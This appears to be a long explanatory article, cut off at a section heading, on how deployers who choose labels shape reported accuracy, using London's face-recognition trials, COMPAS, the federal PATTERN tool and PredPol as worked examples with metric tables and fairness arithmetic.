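# Who defines ground truth when the deployer also grades the system

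## Labels, proxies and error rates

A classifier sorts cases into categories. It might rate a defendant as high or low risk, a post as allowed or forbidden, or a face in a crowd as wanted or unknown. To find out how well it works, someone has to compare its output with the right answers. The right answer on record for a single case is its label, and the full set of labels in an evaluation is the ground truth. People create these labels. An officer records an arrest, a moderator rereads a post, or a doctor writes down a diagnosis, and somebody has decided beforehand that this record will count as the truth.

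The person who decides what counts as ground truth often works for the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. For the most advanced AI models, the deployer is usually also the developer. A deployer that both chooses the labels and publishes the score can raise the score without falsifying any figures. Police forces, social media companies and AI developers all have this power to some degree.

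### Four outcomes

A yes/no prediction can turn out in four ways.

| | Label positive | Label negative |
|---|---|---|
| **System flags the case** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **System does not flag it** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Most published accuracy figures divide one of these counts by a sum of two.

| Ratio | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged cases that are truly positive |
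| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged cases that are truly negative |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of truly positive cases that the system flags |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of truly negative cases that the system flags |

The false discovery rate and the false positive rate can differ by a factor of a thousand, even though they have the same numerator and people could casually describe either as "how often it gets it wrong".

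Suppose a tool predicts which of 1,000 released prisoners will commit another crime, and 400 of them do. Police arrest 200 of the 400 and nobody else. The tool flags 300 people, of whom 240 reoffend, and police arrest 150 of those 240.

| | Scored on reoffending | Scored on arrest |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 240 | 150 |
| False positives | 60 | 150 |
| False negatives | 160 | 50 |
| True negatives | 540 | 650 |
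| Precision | 80% | 50% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 50% |
| Recall | 60% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 18.75% |

Both columns describe the same tool and the same people. Ninety people who reoffended but were not arrested count as correct predictions in the left column and false alarms in the right. Using arrest as the label lowers the tool's measured precision and raises its measured recall, so a vendor could find a flattering number under either label. In practice, nobody could fill in the left column, because undetected crimes leave no record.

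Every percentage in that table depends on three choices people made. The first is what counts as a positive case, which could be a new crime, an arrest or a conviction. The second is how to observe it, which includes whose records to use, what period to cover, and how to treat cases with no record. The third is which ratio to publish.

### Target and proxy

In this example, reoffending is the target, which is what one wants to know, and arrest is the proxy, which is recorded in its place. The risk tools used in American courts and prisons rely on the same proxy. Health care has a similar pair. Hospitals look for the patients with the greatest medical need, but they have on file how much each patient's care cost.

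A proxy does limited harm if it misses cases at random, but more if the misses follow a pattern. In the example, police arrested 150 of the 240 reoffenders whom the tool flagged (62.5%) but only 50 of the 160 whom it missed (31%), so the tool is partly predicting who gets caught. A rival tool might also flag 300 people, of whom 210 reoffend and police arrest 170. Its precision would be higher than the first tool's on arrest (57% against 50%) but lower on reoffending (70% against 80%). A buyer with only arrest records would pick the rival on that evidence, although it is worse at predicting reoffending.

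*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows when leaving an input out of a model improves its predictions. In its example, two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably offended less, because the same number of crimes leads to more arrests where there are more police. A model that includes neighbourhood will correctly predict that he is more likely to be arrested again. It will also rate him as more likely to offend, which is wrong if neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour. The formal result covers models that are linear in the extra input. If, with the other inputs held fixed, the extra input correlates positively with the proxy (here, arrest) and negatively with the target (offending), or the other way round, leaving it out improves predictions of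 the target but worsens predictions of the proxy. When proxy and target differ only by independent random noise, the usual advice to give the model more data generally holds.

It is hard to check which situation one is in. Anyone can compute the correlation with the proxy from the data, but the correlation with the target depends on something nobody recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. They had data on real rearrests but had to simulate offending, under a range of assumptions about how neighbourhood affects crime. Whether location data helped depended on the assumption. A deployer that reports good accuracy on arrests has therefore shown little about how well its system predicts crime, and more arrest data will not change that.

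Social scientists say a measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named after. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied the idea to computational systems. No one can directly observe constructs such as "risk" or "fairness", so every number attached to them depends on a choice of how to measure them. The paper separates validity from reliability, which is only whether repeating the measurement gives about the same result, so an arrest database can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing.

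Validity comes in degrees and has several parts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models that grade text, lists these parts in a table. They raise fairly concrete questions about arrest as a measure of offending. Does it cover everything relevant? It leaves out crimes that nobody reports. Does it agree with other measures of offending, such as surveys of victims? Does it vary with something it is not supposed to measure, such as the number of patrol cars in a district? A published accuracy rate does not show whether the deployer has publicly answered these questions.

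Having experts supply the labels does not always solve the problem. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months watching managers at a large American health care organisation pilot five AI tools. All five had impressive performance figures, measured against labels from qualified experts. Several then did extremely poorly, according to *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, an account of the fieldwork for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review.

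Lebovitz and colleagues base their explanation on the distinction between know-what and know-how. A label records an expert's conclusion (know-what), but the practices and context the expert draws on when a case is uncertain (know-how) never enter the data set. A tool can therefore match the labels very well and still be of little use to people whose skill lies in handling uncertain cases. The vendors had not lied about their numbers. The managers found the gap by trying the tools on their own cases and asking where the labels came from. Five tools in one organisation are too few to establish how common the gap is, but they show that expert labels and an honest calculation do not guarantee a useful tool.

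### Cases without an outcome

Sometimes an outcome is missing because of the decision under evaluation. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail will never learn whether that person would have committed a crime if released, and a bank does not see how a rejected applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call recorded outcomes selective labels when an earlier decision determined which cases have them. Whoever computes the score can drop the cases without outcomes, count them as errors or count them as successes, and each choice gives a different result.

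London's trials of live face recognition show how much can depend on how ground truth is defined. Between 2016 and 2019 the Metropolitan Police ran ten trials in which cameras compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. When the software found a match, it alerted officers in a control room, who judged whether the match was credible. If they thought it was, colleagues on the street tried to stop the person and check their identity.

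Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* and tracked the outcomes of 42 alerts. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible. They went after the other 26 people, lost four in the crowd, and checked the identities of 22. The watchlist match was correct for eight and wrong for 14.

That leaves 20 alerts with no label. The 16 that officers dismissed were probably mostly wrong, but the officers' judgement was a poor guide, since identity checks confirmed only eight of the 26 matches they found credible. The software was therefore right in at least eight of 42 cases (19%) and, if every unchecked alert was correct, in at most 28 (67%). Fussey and Murray were careful to say that the matches were "verifiably correct" eight times, which allows that more could have been correct. News coverage dropped this distinction.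 *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reported that the system was 81% inaccurate, a figure that counts all 20 unchecked alerts as errors.

### One set of trials, four error rates

Thompson also reported that the police preferred instead to divide by all the faces the cameras had processed, which gave an error rate of 0.1% for the same six trials. The reviewers of a similar trial in South Wales used a third method, counting an alert as false when the human operator judged it to be false, which meant that the deployer's own staff did the labelling.

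| What goes over what | Count | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors over all faces scanned (the force's method) | not given | about 0.1% |
| Alerts that operators rejected, over all alerts (the South Wales method) | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Wrong matches over completed identity checks | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| Alerts never confirmed as correct, over all alerts | 34 of 42 | 81% |

All of these figures are calculated correctly. The force's figure is close to a false positive rate, since nearly everyone who walks past a camera is not on the watchlist, and it measures how likely the system is to flag a passer-by by mistake. The figures in the bottom two rows are closer to a false discovery rate, which matters to an officer deciding how much to trust an alert, or to the person just stopped.

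The false positive rate and the share of alerts that are wrong diverge because of the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly positive. It was 40% in the prisoner example but is tiny on a shopping street. Suppose 10,000 people walk by, ten of them are on the watchlist, and the cameras recognise eight of the ten. A false positive rate of 0.1% adds about ten false alerts. More than half of all alerts are then wrong, even though the system wrongly flags only one in a thousand people who are not on the watchlist.

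The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the professional guidance for British police, defines the false alert rate as the number of false alerts divided by the number of people who pass the camera. It advises keeping this rate at 0.1% or less in most settings. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects to that denominator and cites Oxford Circus in February 2020, where the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one true one. The error rate was 0.081% by the police method, which is within the guidance, and 87.5% by the group's method, which divides false alerts by all alerts.

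The group's own running total also needs careful reading. Up to May 2023 it included 150 false matches, about 85% of all matches, but 95 of those came from one weekend, the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, when the force was still using an earlier algorithm. For the six trials that Fussey and Murray watched, the group's table lists eight true matches and 38 false ones, although identity checks had shown only 14 to be false.

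### How the force reports accuracy now

The Metropolitan Police still calculates its false alert rate by dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gave a rate of 0.0003% for the year to September 2025, based on ten false alerts and more than three million faces. It added that officers had spoken to six of the ten people, each for under five minutes, and arrested none. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten were black; the force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to settle whether the imbalance was due to chance, but a single rate for all of London would not have shown it.

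The Metropolitan Police now publishes enough data for outsiders to calculate false alerts as a share of all alerts. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the faces scanned, alerts, arrests and outcomes for each deployment. At Wood Green on 18 March, the system scanned about 31,360 faces and raised 22 alerts, two of them false. The force reports this as an error rate of 0.006%, measured against faces scanned; as a share of alerts, it is 9%. That share was unusually high: across all deployments listed up to 16 October 2026, 17 of roughly 2,880 alerts were false, or 0.6%. On these figures, the old dispute over which denominator to use matters much less in London, because the error rate is now low by either measure.

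The force still assigns the labels itself. Its table has separate columns for true and false alerts that nobody confirmed, with about 50 alerts in the first over the year and none in the second, so the force counted every alert with an unknown outcome as true. Even if all 50 were wrong, the share of false alerts would only rise to a little over 2%. The meaning of "confirmed" would matter more, but the table doesn't define it. Big Brother Watch, writing about earlier deployments, said its observers had seen people trigger an alert and walk on without being stopped, and that the police had sometimes recorded such matches as true.

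"True" here also means only that the face belongs to the person on the list. An alert can be true even if that person should no longer have been on the list, and in the early trials officers stopped people over offences that the courts had already dealt with. Eleven of the 22 alerts at Wood Green led to no action. If an alert counted as true only when it led to an arrest, precision that day would have been 45%.

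The table omits recall. Nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised, and ordinary deployments cannot reveal it. According to the College of Policing, the only way to measure recall is to put known people, such as police staff, on a special list and count how often the cameras catch them walking by. The software's sensitivity affects both kinds of error, so a force can get a very low false alert rate by setting a strict threshold and missing more of the people it is looking for.

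A facial recognition system can have a low false alert rate without making any correct matches, as a second London force has shown. Big Brother Watch (2026) reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* that the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces at railway stations by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones. That is a false alert rate of 0.0003%, the same rate that the Metropolitan Police had called exceptionally low. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by late September the count had passed 500,000 faces, at a cost of £320,000, with still only one false match and no arrests from face recognition. The false alert rate had so improved to 0.0002%.

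## Recidivism scores: COMPAS in Florida and PATTERN in federal prisons

US courts and prisons use risk scores to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. Judges consult the scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and parole boards and prison staff use them later. Two of these tools, COMPAS and PATTERN, have unusually full public records. Journalists tested COMPAS, a commercial product, in 2016, and researchers have argued over the result since. The US Justice Department built PATTERN, uses it in federal prisons and must by law re-examine it every year.

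For a long time, few outsiders checked such tools. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods paper for the 2016 test, cites a 2013 review of 19 risk tools by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh. Most of the tools had only one or two American validation studies, frequently "completed by the same people who developed the instrument".

### How Broward County used COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) was developed and is sold by Northpointe, a private company that now trades as equivant. The questionnaire has more than 130 questions, and staff fill in part of it from official records. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a rebuttal of a critical journal article, most of the questions concern a person's needs and don't affect the risk score. The formula is a trade secret. Scores run from 1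 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered the questionnaire when they arrived in jail. Each defendant awaiting trial received at least three scores, for recidivism (committing another crime), violence and failure to appear in court. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. A Florida State University team had already assessed the tool for the Broward Sheriff's Office in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010).

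### ProPublica's test and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, picked Broward partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. It obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 with a pretrial assessment. The reporters collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016 from the county court's website and matched these to people by name and date of birth, as Blomberg and colleagues had done. A check of 400 random cases found errors in 3.75%.

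ProPublica also took its definition of reoffending from the vendor, which left Northpointe little ground to object that a hostile outsider had invented it. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the score predicted a new misdemeanour or felony within two years, so ProPublica counted new arrests within two years. It left out traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date and charges for older crimes. Also according to the guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones, so ProPublica counted defendants with either a medium or a high score as flagged.

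| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that the score missed, and positive predictive value is another name for precision.

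ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased. Among defendants with no new arrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among those whom police arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have received a low score. The first gap widened when ProPublica used a stricter cut-off and counted only high scores as a flag, with black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged.

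Northpointe replied that ProPublica had applied the wrong test. The company argued for what *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls predictive parity, which requires a flag to be equally likely to be right whatever the defendant's race. COMPAS roughly met that standard, with flags that were right 63% and 59% of the time for the two groups. Other critics of ProPublica preferred calibration, which applies a similar standard at every score from 1 to 10, and COMPAS met that too.

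As with the London cameras, the two measures matter to different people. A judge needs the predictive value to know how far to trust a flag, while the false positive rate matters more to a defendant who would not have reoffended.

### Why equal predictive value forces unequal error rates

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures are mathematically linked. If a share p of N people are arrested again, there are pN positives and (1 − p)N negatives. The score misses a share FNR of the positives, so it correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people.

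The predictive value fixes how many wrong flags come with the correct ones. At a PPV of 0.6, every three correct flags come with two wrong ones, and in general the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of negatives gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This holds for any yes/no score. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 3,000 people, but the base rate is 0.5 in one group and 0.4 in the other.

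| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Correct flags (65% of them) | 975 | 780 |
| Wrong flags (two for every three correct) | 650 | 520 |
| People with no new arrest | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The same share of flagged people are later arrested in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of future arrests. Yet people with no new arrest are 50 percent more likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. That group has more correct flags and, in the same proportion, more wrong ones, which are spread over fewer people with no new arrest. ProPublica and Northpointe could therefore both report accurate figures about the same score.

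The identity rules out equality on every measure at once, but it does not determine the size of the gap in false positive rates. In Broward the false negative rates differed too. If COMPAS had missed only 28% of the white defendants who were later rearrested, the same share as for black defendants, and kept the same predictive value, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 32% instead of 23%. The gap between the groups would have shrunk from 21 percentage points to about 13.

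Whoever designs or tunes a score can choose which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calculated that equalizing false positive rates across groups while keeping predictive value equal would mean missing around 70% of the black defendants who were later rearrested. She thought it better, at least in some cases, to give up equal predictive value, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group.

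Chouldechova also worked out how the gap in false positive rates could affect penalties. She considered a simple rule that gives everyone flagged as high-risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty would then differ between groups by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. If a flag meant a year in jail and no flag meant none, then at the Broward rates, black defendants with no new arrest would get about two and a half months more on average than white defendants with no new arrest. The rule is hypothetical, but it shows why Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", since the equation can't be used to decide who should bear the errors.

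### An error in the data that both sides used

ProPublica published its data, which became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Three years later Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in it by plotting the dates when people took the questionnaire. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had dropped such people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did, which wrongly left 998 people with new arrests in the file.

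ProPublica had written that it removed everyone with less than two years of information. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* said the same about the data for one of its statistical models, calling it "an apples to apples comparison".

Removing the 998 surplus people lowers the overall base rate from 45% to 36%. The false positive rate stays the same because it depends only on people with no new arrest. The false negative rate barely changes because the people removed had much the same scores as the other defendants with new arrests. ProPublica's central finding about race therefore still holds after its error is corrected.

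The correction weakens Northpointe's case. The predictive value falls from 61% to 52%, which means 48% of flags were wrong rather than 39%. It falls from 63% to 55% for black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, widening the gap from about four points to six. Northpointe, in its reply, and the academics who defended it had reanalysed the same file and missed the mistake.

Barenstein thinks that the practical importance may be limited and that Northpointe probably did not make a similar mistake when it built the score. Nobody outside the company can check this, because the data it used are not public.

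### What a new arrest leaves out

Both sides used arrest as a proxy for crime. Chouldechova warned about this at the end of her paper, citing FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, any comparison of error rates may be misleading.

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) worked out how far arrest records could mislead. They call people who reoffend without being arrested hidden recidivists. For simplicity, they assume that there are no false arrests and that the records of black defendants are complete, so all the hidden recidivists are white. One can read this as a stand-in for the milder claim that white offenders escape arrest more often. Under these assumptions, if white and black defendants had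 actually reoffended at the same rate, hidden recidivists would have to make up about 12% of the white defendants, or roughly 294 of the 2,454 in ProPublica's file.

Nobody knows how COMPAS would have rated those 294 people, and the answer matters a lot. The table below shows the paper's method applied to ProPublica's original counts.

| | PPV | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, as recorded | 63% | 45% | 28% |
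| White defendants, as recorded | 59% | 23% | 48% |
| White, if all 294 had low scores | 59% | 29% | 60% |
| White, if the 294 had scores like the recorded recidivists | 77% | 16% | 48% |
| White, if all 294 had medium or high scores | 94% | 5% | 37% |

In the fourth row, COMPAS flags hidden recidivists at the same rate as recorded ones. A flag would then be right 77% of the time for white defendants and 63% of the time for black defendants. COMPAS would fail Northpointe's own test, predictive parity, to the disadvantage of black defendants, and the gap in false positive rates would grow from 21 percentage points to 29. If all the hidden recidivists had low scores, predictive parity would still hold, but the gap in false negative rates would become much larger. The error rates do not become equal in any of the three cases.

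In this exercise, the gap in error rates remains even though the true base rates are assumed to be equal. This counters a popular reading of Chouldechova's identity, that the gap is a harmless by-product of different base rates. Arrest data can neither confirm nor refute the assumption of equal offending. The exercise shows how much each side's verdict depended on true offending rates, which neither side had measured.

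Fogliato and colleagues cite some evidence about the direction of the bias. In surveys, white people were at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, but black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Fogliato and colleagues also analysed data on 55,031 Pennsylvania offenders, in which a risk model appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. They found that, in both datasets, even small biases in the labels could call such conclusions into question.

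Label errors may also explain some of the apparent limits on prediction. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) compared COMPAS with lay people recruited online, using 1,000 of the Broward defendants. Each was right about two-thirds of the time. Both were wrong in 18.9% of cases, and the defendants in those cases were similar to the rest in age and number of prior offences. Tan and colleagues treat these cases as a blind spot shared by people and software. Some of these defendants could instead have reoffended, as both predicted, without being caught by police.

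### Whether violent arrests make a better label

Researchers who distrust arrest records often use only arrests for violent crime. Police have less discretion over arrests for robbery than for marijuana possession, and the racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this idea on ten years of police reports from 16 states. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as black or white, which left 9,181 murders, about 100,000 rapes, a similar number of robberies and more than three million assaults.

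For murder and rape, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates once the analysis allowed for differences between states. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, mainly because police made arrests in fewer cases in jurisdictions where a larger share of offenders were black. The researchers suggest that police may put fewer resources into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are black, and that black communities with a history of heavy policing may be less willing to cooperate.

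A violent-arrest label may therefore undercount black offenders, whereas the usual worry about drug arrests is that they overcount them. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because when Fogliato and colleagues controlled for the features of each crime, the strength and even the direction of the link between race and arrest depended on which crimes they included. The data also contain only crimes reported to the police. Violent-arrest records are thus incomplete, and one cannot assume that they are equally incomplete for each group.

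In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) draw a legal conclusion from the weakness of arrest data: when the measure of error is biased, "error rates are a bad metric for the cost of fairness". Opponents of fairness constraints argue that forcing a model to treat groups more alike makes it less accurate, and so leads to the release of more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this accuracy is measured against arrests. If arrest records exaggerate the differences between groups, a constraint that pulls predictions away from those records may bring them closer to actual offending.

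That is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer. It is a weaker basis for their more ambitious suggestion that a fairer model could also predict violent crime better. They acknowledge that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes, so there is no independent record against which to confirm the improvement. They also claim that models such as COMPAS amplify the bias in their training data, but they treat ProPublica's file as that training data. Barenstein points out that the data Northpointe used to build the score are proprietary.

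### PATTERN and the First Step Act

For federal prisons, the First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to develop a risk assessment system, use it, and then review, validate and publish it every year. The result was PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. Its developer, user and examiner are all part of the department. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the department's research agency, developed the tool in 2019 and runs the yearly reviews. The Federal Bureau of Prisons scores the prisoners and supplies the data. The attorney general approves changes to the tool.

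Unlike COMPAS, PATTERN has a public scoring sheet. It has separate versions for men and women, and for general and violent recidivism. On the general scale for men, being under 26 adds 35 points and a long criminal history adds as many as 40, while completing 11 or more programmes takes off 12. A man needs 39 points or fewer to count as minimum or low risk.

The cutoff between low and medium risk can affect when a prisoner is released. Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit towards earlier release for every 30 days in which they meet the conditions, and those who stay at minimum or low risk earn another five. Prisoners at medium or high risk must petition the warden before they can use their credits.

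The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) defines general recidivism as any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release. Drunk driving counts, but other traffic offences do not. Violent recidivism means a new arrest for an act of violence. Of the 40,293 people in the review, all released in the year to September 2019, 44.8% met the general definition.

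The length of the follow-up changes how good the tool appears to be. For the 16,866 men with a medium or high score on the general scale, the predictive value calculated from the review's counts is 44% after one year, 60% after two and 68% after three, though the men and their scores are the same. Three years is a reasonable period, and a longer one gives a fuller picture of what people do after release. But the 68% is not directly comparable with the COMPAS figures, which are based on two years.

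### What the yearly reviews found

NIJ hires outside consultants for the reviews, most recently Rhys Hester of Clemson University and Ryan Labrecque of the research institute RTI International. In 2023 it added Greg Ridgeway, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania. *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023), a journal article by the two lead reviewers and a colleague, is described as the "first external validation". In this field "external" usually means that the data are new, and the examiners need not be independent of the agency.

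In the first review, in January 2021, an independent check of the data and code behind PATTERN found discrepancies in how its developers had scored, coded and specified the risk items. The Bureau of Prisons had already begun scoring everyone in its custody, and the published scoring sheet contained errors. The bureau first corrected those errors without recalculating the weight of each item. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, published that December, describes how consultants and the bureau's research office corrected the underlying measures. The Justice Department formally adopted the rebuilt tool, version 1.3, in April 2022.

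A wrong score can put a prisoner in the wrong risk level and deprive him of credits. The 2024 review describes the scoring errors in a footnote but doesn't report how many prisoners were put in the wrong level as a result.

Every review has also reported results by race, and the findings are uncomfortable for the department. These are the 2024 results for men on the general scale, counting anyone with a medium or high score as flagged.

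| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest or return within three years | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% | 37% |

Among men with no new arrest, black men were more than twice as likely as white men to have been flagged. NIJ correctly notes, citing Chouldechova, that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness when base rates differ, but the difference in base rates explains little of this gap. If black men had the same predictive value and false negative rate as white men, her equation would give them a false positive rate of 25% at their base rate of 50%. The white men's rate is 19%, and the black men's actual rate is 41%. Predictive value is also lower for black men, so PATTERN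 does worse for them than for white men on both ProPublica's preferred measure and Northpointe's.

The point is clearer in the figures for women. Black women had a lower rate of new arrests and returns than white women, 27% against 34%. Yet PATTERN gave a medium or high score to 21% of black women and 20% of white women.

NIJ gives most weight to a third test, which compares people with the same score. On the general scale, black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend, as the review defines it, than white men with equal scores, and Hispanic men were 4.3 points less likely. The difference for black women was 7.9 points, up from 6.9 a year earlier. Native Americans, by contrast, reoffended at rates 11 to 13 points higher than their scores implied. NIJ calls these disparities its leading concern about PATTERN.

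The corrections so far have been modest. The attorney general moved the boundaries between risk levels in 2022, which reduced the tool's racial impact. According to NIJ, rebuilding the tool as version 1.3 did not change the bias in either direction, because the original version had the same pattern.

The reviews have also fallen behind the law's yearly schedule. They came out in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024, and in November 2025 the last of these was still the newest listed by the Federal Bureau of Prisons. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), confirmed in January 2026 that PATTERN version 1.3 was still current. GAO's *Federal Prisons* adds that the department's separate duty to report to Congress each year on the First Step Act lapsed in 2025, and recommends that Congress consider renewing it.

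### What revalidation left alone

If the department had not been required to revalidate the tool, it might never have found the coding errors, and outsiders would probably not have the tables needed to calculate the figures above. The department publishes counts by race, score and outcome, which is far more than Northpointe has offered. The reviews have done much more to check the tool's arithmetic than to change what it counts, or even how staff apply it.

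A small example is the points PATTERN takes off for prisoners enrolled in a high-school equivalency course. When the consultants validated the tool, they counted people waiting for a place as not enrolled, but the Bureau of Prisons counts them as enrolled. A woman on a waiting list therefore scores three points lower on the general scale than she would in the version the consultants tested. The 2023 review pointed out this discrepancy, and it was still there in 2024. Completing certain programmes also lowers a prisoner's score, and GAO separately found inaccuracies in the bureau's records of who took part in programmes.

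The larger omission is that no review tests whether new arrests and returns to custody track offending. Each measures PATTERN against those records, and so can report that it remains "a strong and valid predictor" of recidivism. The consultants do compare general with violent recidivism, and the results hint at how much the choice of label matters. Relative to white men, PATTERN overestimates black men's risk on the general scale but underestimates it by 4.9 points on the violent scale, so whether the tool seems too harsh or too lenient towards black men depends on which arrests one counts.

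In its 2024 review, NIJ acknowledges concerns that the outcome measure records arrests rather than convictions, and that criminal history, one of the most heavily weighted items in the score, may be biased. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a measure of reconviction, which NIJ hopes could reduce some of the racial disparity.

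A conviction is stronger evidence of a crime than an arrest, and counting convictions instead would exclude people whom police arrested but prosecutors let go. But it would still miss every offender whom nobody caught, and the results would depend on the decisions of prosecutors and courts as well as police. Convictions also come from the same government that runs the prisons. A survey of victims or former prisoners would at least provide a second source, though neither could reliably label each individual.

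The existing label will be harder to interpret for the next group due for review, people released in the year to September 2020. They are the first whose PATTERN scores could have affected their release, since the tool came into use in January 2020. NIJ warns that the pandemic and that summer's unrest may have changed how police made arrests. If police made fewer arrests, recorded recidivism and PATTERN's predictive value would both fall, even if former prisoners committed as many crimes as before. Reconviction data might help show whether policing or offending had changed, but in August 2024 NIJ could not say when the data would be available.

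## Police software: PredPol's crime forecasts and ShotSpotter's gunshot alerts

Police records also serve as ground truth for software used to decide where to send officers. Those officers then write some of the records used to score the software, so a forecast can help produce the evidence that confirms it. This problem recurs throughout the history of PredPol, which forecast where and when crimes would occur. ShotSpotter, which uses a network of microphones to detect gunfire, has a related problem because police who answer an alert and find nothing often can't tell whether it was a false alarm or a real shot that left no trace.

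The company behind PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation by The Markup with the news site Gizmodo, reported that the company sent more than 5.9 million forecasts to 38 American law enforcement agencies between 2018 and 2021. Reporters found the forecasts on an unsecured server linked from the Los Angeles police website. The Markup explained in its account of the methods (2021) that few outsiders had tested such software because the companies had not released their raw data.

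### How PredPol chose its boxes

Police departments gave PredPol an automatic feed of crime reports and chose which crimes to forecast. The software used only the type, place and time of past crimes. It divided the map into squares about 150 metres (500 feet) across and marked those with the highest expected crime for the coming shift. Officers were supposed to "get in the box", meaning patrol a marked square, whenever they were not answering calls.

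The formula comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, give the expected rate of crime in square n at time t as:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The background rate μₙ reflects how much crime the square had over the past year. The sum runs over every earlier crime in the square, which occurred at times tᵢ. Each crime raises the rate by θω, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. On average, one crime sets off θ more crimes.

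Suppose a square has a background rate of one burglary every 100 days, and both θ and ω are 0.1, with time in days. A new burglary adds 0.01 to the daily rate, which doubles it. A week later, half of that increase is gone. During the trial described below, the software re-estimated the formula every morning and put the 20 highest-ranked squares on a map for each shift.

### The field trial

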